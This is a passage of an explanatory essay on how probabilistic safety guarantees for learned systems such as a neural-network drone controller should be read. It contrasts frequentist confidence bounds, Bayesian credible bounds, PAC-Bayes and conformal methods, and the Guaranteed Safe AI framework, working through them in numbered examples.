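# What a guaranteed probability of safety means for a learned system

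## What a safety guarantee claims and where its probability comes from

A probabilistic safety guarantee is a claim that a system will avoid a specified harm with at least a given probability. A simple example is "this system is safe with probability 0.999999". Makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors already work to standards of this kind. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, includes similar assurances for AI among the goals worth working towards.

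That claim specifies a system, an outcome and a number, but it is incomplete. Every probability is defined over some set of ways things could have gone, and the claim omits that set. The 0.999999 might be the share of flights on which the weather does no damage, the share of test campaigns whose statistics come out right, or the strength of an engineer's belief that the design is sound. Without knowing which of these it is, a reader can't tell what evidence would show the number to be wrong.

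The gap matters a lot for learned systems, whose behaviour or model of the world engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. Engineers have to infer the quantities that determine how often such a system fails, because nobody specifies them in advance. That inference is itself uncertain, and it is easy to combine this uncertainty with chance variation, such as the weather, in a single probability.

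### A drone with 10,000 clean flights

Suppose a drone's controller, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, is a neural network. After training, the developers freeze the network and make 10,000 test flights without a crash. Suppose also that the flights are representative, which is a strong assumption in practice. It means that each flight is an independent draw from the same mix of routes, loads and weather that the drone will meet in service.

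How often the drone crashes depends on facts that nobody knows exactly, such as how often severe gusts come, how the network reacts to a gust from behind, and how far the sensors drift in the cold. Together, these facts are called the parameters, θ (theta). Anyone who knew θ could work out the failure probability, p(θ), which is the chance of a crash in a single flight. They would know how often flights like tomorrow's crash, but not whether tomorrow's will. The developers do not know θ, but they have the data, D, from 10,000 flights without a crash.

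Three further quantities connect D to θ. The prior, π(θ), is the probability that the developers give to each value of θ before the test flights. The likelihood, P(D | θ), is the probability of the record they saw if θ is the true value. For independent flights without a crash it is

P(D | θ) = (1 − p(θ))¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The posterior, π(θ | D), is the probability they give to θ after the flights. Bayes' theorem, which Fowlie (2026), in *It's all in your head*, sets out for models in physics, yields it from the other two:

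π(θ | D) = P(D | θ) π(θ) / P(D).

The term P(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

To keep the arithmetic small, suppose the developers consider only three possible failure probabilities and think them equally likely at the outset.

| Failure probability p(θ) | Prior | Likelihood of 10,000 clean flights | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
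| 1 in 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The flights nearly rule out a crash rate of one in 1,000. They do much less to distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million, because a clean record would be unsurprising at either rate. The developers can say they believe, with probability 0.73, that the drone's chance of a safe flight is 0.999999. Calling the drone safe with probability 0.999999, without mentioning the 0.73, would be a different and much stronger claim.

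### Four things the probability can range over

In the formulas below, everything to the right of the bar is fixed, and the probability is taken over other quantities. The symbol ε (epsilon) is the claimed limit on the failure probability, and δ (delta) is the allowed probability that the claim is wrong.

The most familiar case is noise in the environment. The parameters stay fixed, and only the gusts and sensor errors vary from flight to flight:

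P(crash | θ) = p(θ) ≤ ε.

The claim that a drone crashes with probability at most ε in a given environment is true if, in a long run of flights there, a share of at most ε ends in a crash. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (Lavaei, 2025) bounds a probability of this sort. It considers a system whose next state depends on its present state and control input through two matrices, A and B, plus random noise. A and B are unknown but fixed. Lavaei derives a lower bound on the probability that the system stays out of an unsafe region for a set number of steps. The bound comes from a "barrier certificate", a function that is low wherever the system may start and high everywhere in the unsafe region. The controller must also keep the function's expected value at the next step below a limit that depends on its present value. To reach the unsafe region, the system would have to move from low values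 of the function to high ones, and the condition on the expected value restricts how often noise can push it that far.

Now keep the drone and its parameters fixed and let the data vary. Imagine that the developers repeat the whole campaign of 10,000 flights many times and each time compute from the results an upper limit b(D) on the failure probability. The claim is then

P(p(θ) ≤ b(D) | θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for every θ.

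It is true if, whatever the parameters are, at least a share 1 − δ of those campaigns would produce a limit at or above the real failure probability. Statisticians call this limit, b(D), a confidence bound. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) states that its bounds hold with confidence 1 − δ "with respect to the realizations of D", which means that the data are what varies. It models the data as independent draws from one fixed distribution, which need not be known.

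The guarantee also depends on how the developers used the data. In the ordinary test-set method, they may not train on the flights that they later count, because the controller would then depend on the data used to test it. Using more of the flights for training improves the controller but loosens the bound, because fewer are left for testing. The Pick-to-Learn method of Paccagnan and colleagues needs no separate test set. It trains on a small part of the data, finds the data point on which the result does worst, adds that point to the training set and trains again. The fewer points it has needed when it stops, the better the guarantee. The probability is still over the draw of the data, but the controller now varies with that draw, as the bound does.

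A claim about belief turns this arrangement round. The data stay fixed at what the developers saw, and the probability ranges over the values that θ might have:

P(p(θ) ≤ ε | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

This guarantee is true if the posterior probabilities of all the parameter values with a failure probability of at most ε add up to 1 − δ or more. Statisticians call such an ε a credible bound. In the table above, these posterior probabilities add up to 0.73 when ε is one in a million. The 0.73 follows from the prior, the likelihood and the 10,000 flights, so further flights could not show that it was miscalculated. They would produce a new posterior.

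The last source of probability lies inside the computer. Training a neural network involves random choices, which a starting number called a seed determines, and two seeds can give two different controllers from the same data. Many checking procedures are random as well, because they sample cases instead of going through all of them. Write c(s) for the controller that comes from seed s, and p(θ, c(s)) for its failure probability. Then a claim about training is

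P(p(θ, c(s)) ≤ ε | θ, D) ≥ 1 − δ,

which is true if at least a share 1 − δ of seeds leads to a controller that is safe enough. A claim about the check is

P(the check gives a correct verdict | θ, D, s) ≥ 1 − δ,

which is true if at least a share 1 − δ of repeated checks of this one controller would come out right. The distinction has practical weight. A developer who trains 100 controllers and finds 99 of them safe has learned something about the training recipe, but the drone flies with one controller, and that one may be the hundredth.

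*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) has both kinds of randomness in one experiment. Three controllers for a simulated robot were trained from three seeds, for 10 million steps each, and evaluated on 256 starting situations fixed beforehand. For all six set-ups, the paper certifies that the outcome of interest had a probability above 0.5 under a small shift of bounded size, with a probability of at most 0.001 that any of the certificates was wrong. The 0.001 is the error rate of the statistical check, not the robot's failure rate. The certified probability of the outcome is only "above 0.5", and it applies to those 256 starting situations.

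Control engineers often nest one of these probabilities inside another. Lavaei attaches a confidence level to the safety probability, which gives a claim of the form P(P(safe) ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − δ. The inner probability is over noise while the system runs, and the outer one is over noise in the experiment that supplied the data. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) has the same two layers, with ε for the inner and δ for the outer ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). The method uses finitely many samples of the disturbances to bound what a single step can do. Applying that bound over K steps gives a chance of at least (1 − ε)ᴷ of reaching a target region while avoiding the unsafe one. The system cannot leave the target region once inside, so the guarantee extends to unlimited time.

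A safety guarantee can include two probabilities that are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer can claim, with 99% confidence, that at least 95% of a drone's flights will be safe. Someone who reports this as "99% safe" has mistaken the confidence in the claim for the share of flights that will be safe. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, call this kind of mistake "construct drift", where a researcher computes an uncertainty for one object and then uses it to support a conclusion about another. They find it widespread in machine learning for science. For instance, physicists report the spread between several trained networks as "uncertainty", although it has no known error rate and can't properly be interpreted as a degree of belief.

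### Chance and belief

These formulas involve two kinds of uncertainty. Chance, or aleatory uncertainty, is the variation that remains even when the parameters are known. Belief, or epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about the parameters or the model itself. Fowlie illustrates the difference with a computer program that prints either 1 or 0. The program might compute the 10,000th binary digit of pi, so the answer is fixed but unknown to the user. Or it might use a physical source of randomness, so the answer varies from run to run. The user is equally unable to predict the output in either case. The drone's next gust is like the output of the random source, while its value of θ is fixed but unknown, like the digit of pi.

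On the frequentist interpretation, a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. The simplest version counts only actual cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that a class of n cases can then only yield multiples of 1/n. The drone's 10,000 flights would therefore give it a crash probability of exactly zero, and no set of 10,000 flights could ever give it one of one in a million. Most frequentists have instead meant the frequency that would emerge if the trials went on forever, which nobody can observe. The frequency also depends on which class is counted. The drone's next flight belongs to the class of all its flights, to the class of night flights and to the class of night flights over water, and the crash rate may differ in each. Richard von Mises, one of the founders of the view, accepted the consequence that a single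 person's "probability of death" has no meaning. Similarly, the drone has one value of θ, not a long run of them, so on this interpretation nobody can speak of the probability that θ has a particular value. Frequentists instead attach their guarantees to the method of inference, whose results do form a long run.

On the Bayesian interpretation, a probability is a rational person's degree of belief. The classic way to measure it is by betting. An engineer who believes to degree 0.999999 that a flight will end safely regards 99.9999 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays one pound if it does. Such beliefs must obey the rules of probability, usually on the grounds that a person whose beliefs break them can be made to lose money for certain. If the engineer's fair prices for "crash" and "no crash" add up to only 90 pence, a bettor can buy both tickets and collect a pound whatever happens.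 A Bayesian can give a probability to θ, or to a single flight. But the rules require only that beliefs be coherent, so two engineers with different priors can reason correctly from the same 10,000 flights and reach different probabilities. Trivedi and Nord add that Bayesian regions typically carry no guarantee about how often they would be right over repeated samples.

The frequentist and Bayesian readings differ because nobody knows θ. If θ were known, a frequentist and a Bayesian would both give the drone's next flight a crash probability of p(θ). The philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule, the Principal Principle, under which a person who knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no other evidence about it, should believe in the event to degree x. Fowlie reaches the same result from a theorem of Bruno de Finetti about repeatable trials.

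Many writers in machine learning define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data could reduce. This rule of thumb mostly works for the drone, since another million flights would separate a crash rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million. But *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual way of distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty contains contradictions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the link to reducibility, and discusses a result on large networks in which uncertainty about the internal weights persists even though the data fully determine what the network does. That uncertainty is harmless for safety, because the weights in question all produce the same behaviour. Other cases are less harmless. If no test flight ever meets ice, our uncertainty about how the controller handles ice is epistemic, but a million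 more flights of the same kind wouldn't reduce it.

Epistemic uncertainty is even harder to quantify. *Position* (2025) considers a learner who has narrowed the options to two models that predict different outcomes with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain. So a report that a developer has "reduced epistemic uncertainty" has to define the term to be meaningful. The formulas above avoid this problem because they use the posterior itself rather than a single measure of its spread.

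### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal for attaching such numbers to advanced AI. It argues that testing alone cannot give high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a failure and the conditions of use may come to differ from those of the test. It proposes an alternative with three parts. A world model describes mathematically what the system's actions lead to, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to check the system against the specification and returns a quantitative guarantee, ideally with a proof that others can inspect. For the drone, the world model would cover aerodynamics, weather and obstacles, the specification might be "no collision during the flight", and the verifier would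 compute or bound the probability that the controller meets it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also define the framework formally. Let c be the controller (they say "policy"), a rule that turns past observations and actions into a probability distribution over next actions. The other parts are then functions:

- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation.
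- The specification ψ (psi) takes a controller and a world model and returns one value between 0 and 1.
- The verifier V takes the same two inputs and returns a *set* of values between 0 and 1, as its computation or estimate of ψ(c, m).

The tuple ⟨c, m, ψ, V⟩ is a Guaranteed Safe AI system if V(c, m) falls within a range that society has declared permissible.

A world model should be able to return a set of distributions because the evidence does not always single one out. Economists and philosophers call this Knightian uncertainty, and they call the set a credal set. Suppose the weather records leave it open whether a severe gust strikes one flight in 100 or three in 100, and the controller loses the drone in one severe gust out of 10,000. The chance of a crash is then between one and three in a million. The specification ψ has to turn this range into one value, and a cautious specification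 uses the worst case, a safety probability of 0.999997. The verifier may be unable to compute that figure exactly and may return a range from 0.999996 to 0.999998. More computing time could narrow the verifier's range, but reducing the uncertainty about gusts requires better weather records. If the permissible range begins at 0.999999, the drone fails the safety requirement, although a specification that used the best case would have put it exactly at the limit. Much of the final number's meaning therefore depends on which case ψ uses.

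All four kinds of probability can enter such a guarantee. With a single fixed world model, the probability is over noise. Developers may also estimate a controller's performance from data, in which case the guarantee also depends on which data were drawn. Where engineers cannot write the model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning a posterior P(T | D) over theories T of how the world works, which adds probability as degree of belief. That posterior usually cannot be calculated exactly, so the methods they discuss approximate it by training networks or by random sampling. They also allow the verifier to be random. Their scale of verifiers runs from level 0, no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing up to level 9, a bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, and level 10, where the proof is also short enough for people to read. They hold that strong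 guarantees need level 8 or higher.

Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has a similar programme, but its plans have changed. As Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, the original aim was a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". Timely international agreement on that now looks less likely. AI has also advanced faster than expected, and the programme has moved £18 million from training models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, which will be applied first to cybersecurity. Probabilities of harm are still of interest, and one form of specification that Ammann describes is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. For the drone, this would limit how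 much risk flying adds compared with leaving it on the ground, and that added risk is again a different quantity from p(θ).

Even at level 10, the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Song and colleagues describe formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". If the drone's world model leaves out ice, the verifier's probability can be correct for the model but far too high for a flight in icy weather. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to include uncertainty about the model in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, they say, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in 10,000 and a flight of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 0.90. The proof does not establish ε, so developers have to get it from evidence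 about the world.

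## The frequentist reading: a promise about the procedure

A confidence bound's guarantee applies to the method that produced it, not to the particular drone. The method's coverage is the share of repeated test campaigns in which its bound is at or above the true failure probability. For a 95% bound (δ = 0.05), the coverage must be at least 95% whatever the parameters are.

### From a clean record to a bound

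If the drone crashes with probability p on each flight, n independent flights all end safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The developers find the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly δ, and report it as their bound, b:

(1 − b)ⁿ = δ, which gives b = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bound is about 3 divided by the number of clean flights. The drone's 10,000 clean flights give a bound of about 3 in 10,000, or 4.6 in 10,000 at 99% confidence. If there are crashes, the developers find the p at which that many crashes or fewer would have probability δ. One crash in 10,000 flights raises the 95% bound to 4.7 in 10,000.

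Suppose the true crash rate is 4 in 10,000. The bound is too low only when the campaign produces no crashes, which happens 1.8% of the time. If the true rate is one in a million, the bound is never too low. The 95% is the minimum coverage over all possible crash rates, and the actual coverage is often higher.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a real test of this kind. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. Setting b = 0.001 and δ = 0.01 in the equation gives n = 4,603, the number of demands without a failure needed to support the claim with 99% confidence. The operator had a simulator that all sides accepted as representative, and planned to run 5,000 demands. If the software had failed once and testing had continued, the same claim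 would have needed 6,636 demands in total.

In practice, engineers would fix the fault and start the test again. But Littlewood and Wright point out that a system that keeps taking the same test will eventually pass, even if nobody fixes anything. A system that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a better than even chance of passing at least once in 70 attempts. Allowing retests therefore changes the procedure and raises its error rate above the 1% on the certificate.

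### The cost of very small numbers

For a system that runs continuously, the equation becomes e^(−λt) = δ, where λ is the failure rate per hour and t is the number of failure-free hours. At 95% confidence, t is about 3/λ. Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion per hour. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single copy. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 that includes the same 3 billion hours.

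Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see a single failure in a system that fails with probability one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. The wait would be 1,141,550 years with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They note that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

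Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to remove bugs, watch the failure rate fall and extrapolate. One program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after testers removed one bug and 0.0008 after they removed six. Extrapolating the trend, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Confirming that shared failures are rare enough takes as much testing as confirming the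 original claim. So in both cases the small number depends on an assumption that would take too much testing to check.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, contains the best-known calculation for learned systems. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

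Waymo (2026) has since counted over 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June 2026, close to the lowest of RAND's figures. But that RAND figure assumes no deaths and an unchanging car, and driving that far would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Crashes are more frequent than deaths, so their rate is much easier to assess. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent comparison over roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where people would have had about 200, a difference that chance could hardly explain. Inferring a lower death rate from this requires an assumption about how crashes relate to deaths.

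### Bounds for a controller chosen from the data

So far we have assumed that the developers froze the controller before testing it. Suppose instead that they have recordings of 10,000 flight conditions, each drawn independently from the distribution of conditions the drone will meet, and can simulate any controller in all of them. They try M controllers and keep one that never crashes. The bound of 3 in 10,000 no longer holds, because if they try enough bad controllers, one will pass every simulation by luck.

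A generalisation bound corrects for this. A controller with a failure probability above ε gets through all n conditions with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability that *any* of the M controllers is that bad and still gets through is at most M times as large. Setting M(1 − ε)ⁿ equal to δ gives

ε ≈ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With a million candidates and 95% confidence, ε is about 17 in 10,000. The chosen controller is "probably approximately correct", where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" refers to 1 − δ, a probability over the draw of the 10,000 conditions. The bound covers all M controllers at once, so the developers may choose among the crash-free ones however they like.

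A neural network has far too many possible settings for M to be useful. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count with a distance. Before seeing the data, the developers fix a probability distribution Q₀ over controllers. Training produces a new distribution Q, and they draw the controller they use from it. In the form that *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, for every Q:

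average true failure rate ≤ average failure rate on the data + √[(KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The averages are over controllers drawn from Q, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q from Q₀. If these controllers never crash on the data and the divergence is 5, then 10,000 conditions give a bound of 0.02 at 95% confidence. Classical versions give a slightly larger bound because they add a term that grows with the logarithm of n. Researchers call Q₀ a prior and Q a posterior, but neither has to represent anyone's beliefs. The bound still holds if Q₀ is badly chosen, but it is looser.

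*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) emphasises that such guarantees apply to a distribution of controllers. An average failure rate of 0.02 could mean that every controller crashes on one flight in 50, or that one controller in 50 crashes on every flight and the others never crash. The paper also notes that most of these bounds assume a maximum loss. This is harmless if the loss only records whether there was a crash. If the loss has no natural maximum, as with distance off course, engineers have to cap it, and the bound then becomes less sensitive near the cap, where the worst flights are.

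Roboticists use these bounds both to certify trained robots and as an objective to minimise during training, according to the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026). *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) bounds a controller's true cost from its cost on a finite dataset, and reports better performance on new data in synthetic and robotic tasks. The guarantee covers environments the robot has never seen, provided that they come from the same process as the data.

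### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a limit for the next outcome rather than for a failure rate. For the drone it could work as follows:

1. Choose a score that is larger when things go worse, such as the greatest distance during a flight between the predicted path and the real one.
2. Record the score on n calibration flights that played no part in training.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed probability of error.
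4. Predict that the next flight's score will be no higher than that.

The method assumes that the flights are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. The new flight's score is then equally likely to take any rank among all n + 1 scores. With 99 calibration flights and an α of 0.05, the developers use the 95th smallest score as the limit, and the next flight's score stays within it with probability at least 95%. They don't need to assume anything about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the predictions, though poor predictions produce a wide limit.

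*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this method to set an alarm threshold for a robot that handles a bottle. If the predicted chance of a spill reaches the threshold, a fallback controller takes over. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) checks whether a controller reaches its target without hitting obstacles, and scores each trajectory as a whole. Successive moments within a trajectory depend on each other, but separate trajectories can be independent and therefore exchangeable. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which is closer to the drone case, presents a proof of concept for a monitor that warns test pilots before a manoeuvre becomes unsafe.

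The probability here is over the calibration flights and the next flight together. Suppose the developers take the largest score from 10,000 calibration flights as their limit. The next flight will exceed it with probability at most 1 in 10,001, about a third of the confidence bound from the same number of flights. But 1 in 10,001 is an average over campaigns. In some campaigns the largest score happens to be low, and later flights exceed it more often. For scores that vary continuously, more than 3 in 10,000 later flights exceed the limit in about 5% of campaigns. The two results are consistent, because the confidence bound covers all but that 5% of campaigns, while the smaller number limits only the average.

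Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, compares two methods on an image-segmentation task. One kept risk below a tolerated level on average over the calibration data. The other, stricter method had to keep risk below that level with probability at least 0.8. The averaging method exceeded the level in more than 20% of cases, while the stricter one met its target.

Coverage is also an average over conditions. Suppose one flight in 20 meets a storm, and a limit holds for 98% of flights in calm weather and 40% of flights in storms. The limit still holds for 95% of flights overall. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) applies the method to the errors of a learned model. It explicitly adopts this "marginal" kind of coverage, and its guarantee holds over a finite period of operation.

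### One dataset and one system

The main objection to all these guarantees is that they answer a question nobody asked. It can be set out in steps:

1. The 95% in a confidence bound is a probability over datasets, with the parameters fixed.
2. After the campaign there is only one dataset and one bound, 3 in 10,000. The drone's failure probability is either below it or not.
3. Whoever decides whether to fly wants to know how likely this drone is to be safe, given this dataset.
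4. A probability over datasets, given the parameters, does not determine a probability for the parameters, given the dataset.
5. So the 95% is not the probability that this drone is safe.

Frequentists themselves accept the second step. Kalra and Paddock explain in a footnote that once the data are in, an interval either contains the true rate or doesn't, so they say "confidence" rather than "probability".

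The fourth step is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an industry builds 1,000 controllers. Of these, 990 crash on 4 flights in 10,000, and ten crash on one flight in a million. Each makes 10,000 test flights. About 18 of the bad controllers get through without a crash, as do practically all of the good ones. The bound is too low for those 18 and for no others, so the procedure is right more than 98% of the time, above the promised 95%. But of the 28 controllers with a clean record, 18 have a crash rate above their certified bound. A buyer who sees a clean record and a "95% confidence" bound would be wrong to conclude that the bound is probably true. This example uses only a count of controllers, not anyone's beliefs.

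I think a frequentist should object to the third step. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes classical confidence as a measure of how hard a test challenges an unreliable system. If the failure rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. On this view, a test is meant to stop bad systems from getting through, and a test of 10,000 flights does that well, since it stopped 972 of the 990 bad controllers.

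This error control needs no prior, so two engineers who disagree about the drone will compute the same bound from the same flights. This is an advantage when there are few or no failures, because a Bayesian answer then depends heavily on the prior. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculated that, instead of RAND's 275 million miles, an assessor who began with strong confidence in the cars would need 69 million, and one who began with little would need 476 million. A regulator can also audit the frequentist procedure by simulating drones with known crash rates, running the campaign thousands of times and counting how often the bound falls below the known rate.

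This is a good reply for a regulator who sees every campaign, including the failed ones, and cares about the error rate of the whole scheme. It is much less useful to the buyer with one certificate, whose question is about the 28 controllers that passed. Answering that question requires some idea of how many controllers were good to begin with. Littlewood and Wright add that being 99% confident of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 doesn't tell an operator how likely the system is to survive a year of demands. The bound doesn't limit how bad the system might be in the remaining 1% of cases.

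### Events that happen once, and classes of events

Suppose the drone has to make a single rescue flight through volcanic ash, and the test record contains no similar flight. Then n = 0, and a record with no failures is certain whatever p is, so the only available upper bound on p is 1, which rules out nothing. If the flight succeeds, the 95% bound for a second one falls only to 0.95.

The long run in a frequentist guarantee doesn't have to consist of identical flights. Someone who computes 95% bounds throughout a career, each for a different problem, will be right at least 95% of the time, so a guarantee can apply to a system that exists only once. But each bound still needs repeated trials of its own. For an outcome that can happen only once, such as a disaster that ends the whole enterprise, the frequentist has to use trials from a wider class of events or take the probability from a model,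 in which case the probability is only as accurate as the model.

Borrowing trials raises the reference class problem, which also affects ordinary flights. Suppose 500 of the drone's 10,000 clean flights were at night, and 20 of those 500 were over water. Tomorrow's flight will be at night over water.

| Class of flights | Clean flights | 95% upper bound on the crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
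| Night flights | 500 | 6 in 1,000 |
| Night flights over water | 20 | 14 in 100 |

Each bound comes from a valid procedure, yet the largest is more than 400 times the smallest. The narrowest class most closely resembles tomorrow's flight but has the least data. Choosing the widest class is reasonable if darkness and water don't affect the controller, but the 10,000 flights alone can't establish that. Someone has to judge it from knowledge of how the sensors work.

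Daniels and Tudor give an example in which the wide class misleads. A program that cannot handle 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without failure, and it fails the next day. The clean record supports a 95% bound of about one failure in 12,000 hours. If the leap-day breakdown counts as one failure every four years, that bound is correct. But it is an average over the calendar, so it is useless for predicting whether the program will work on 29 February.

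The benchmark for "safe enough" also depends on the class chosen. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes motorcyclists, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall rate. Excluding them would lower the benchmark and increase the miles driverless cars must drive to show they meet it. Using the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles would reduce the requirement from 275 million miles without a death to about 173 million.

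For a learned system, choosing the class is most awkward after each update. If the developers retrain the drone's network after the 10,000 flights, Daniels and Tudor would restart the count, because they consider a reliability claim valid only for the version tested. Zhao and colleagues accepted in 2020 that a constant failure rate may be a fair first approximation while the learned part changes, if a simpler safety subsystem keeps the overall rate low. On their view, whether the old flights still count depends on an engineering judgement about that subsystem, and the 95% does not include the chance that this judgement is wrong.

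## The Bayesian reading: a degree of belief given the data

A buyer wants to know how likely a drone is to crash, given that it has flown 10,000 times without crashing. A confidence bound doesn't give that probability. A Bayesian can calculate it, but only after specifying a prior, which is how probable each crash rate was before the flights. With no crashes, two simple priors give answers that differ by a factor of 10,000.

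### A uniform prior

Let the crash probability p be any number between 0 and 1, and suppose the developers begin by treating every value as equally likely. This is the uniform prior. After n clean flights, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior density

π(p | D) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ,

a curve that is highest at zero and falls away steeply. The posterior predictive probability of a crash on the next flight is the average of p under this curve. It comes to 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 10,002.

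The area under the curve up to a value b is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this area to 0.95 gives a 95% credible bound of 3 in 10,000. The confidence bound solves the same equation with n in place of n + 1, so the two bounds are practically identical. But only developers who hold the uniform prior may say that this drone's crash rate is below 3 in 10,000 with probability 0.95. For a buyer who knew that 990 of an industry's 1,000 controllers were bad, the probability was only 10 in 28.

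The chance of m more clean flights is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean flights, the chance of another 10,000 is almost exactly one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same for software that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t = t₀. An assessor with no other knowledge who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion hours without failure.

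The uniform prior is a strong assumption, though it may look like a neutral statement of ignorance. Before any flights, it gives a 50% chance that the drone crashes on more than half of them, and only a 1 in 10,000 chance that it crashes less than once in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their uniform prior is unrealistic. They also tried to represent ignorance more fully by shrinking the prior's parameters towards zero, but found that with no failures on record this yields no usable prediction.

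Littlewood and Strigini then asked what prior would make a short test sufficient. Suppose the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours, and the software has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Before the test begins, one prior that would make it sufficient already gives the software a 0.458 chance of surviving a million hours. The 1,000 hours raise that to 0.5. So the assessor must already believe nearly everything the test was supposed to show, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that such a belief needs a scientific foundation.

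### Half the belief on a faultless controller

Now suppose the developers think the controller may have no faults. They put half of their prior on p = 0 and spread the other half uniformly over the remaining values.

A faultless drone is certain to produce a clean record, while a faulty one does so with probability 1/(n + 1), because almost all the crash rates in the uniform half would have caused a crash by now. The clean record is therefore 10,001 times as likely if the drone is faultless, and the probability of a fault falls from 0.5 to 1 in 10,002. If there is a fault, the next flight crashes with probability 1 in 10,002, as before. The predictive crash probability is the product of these two probabilities, about 1 in 100 million. The chance of any crash in the next 10,000 flights falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20,000. The 95% credible bound is exactly zero, since more than 95% of the posterior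 now lies on p = 0.

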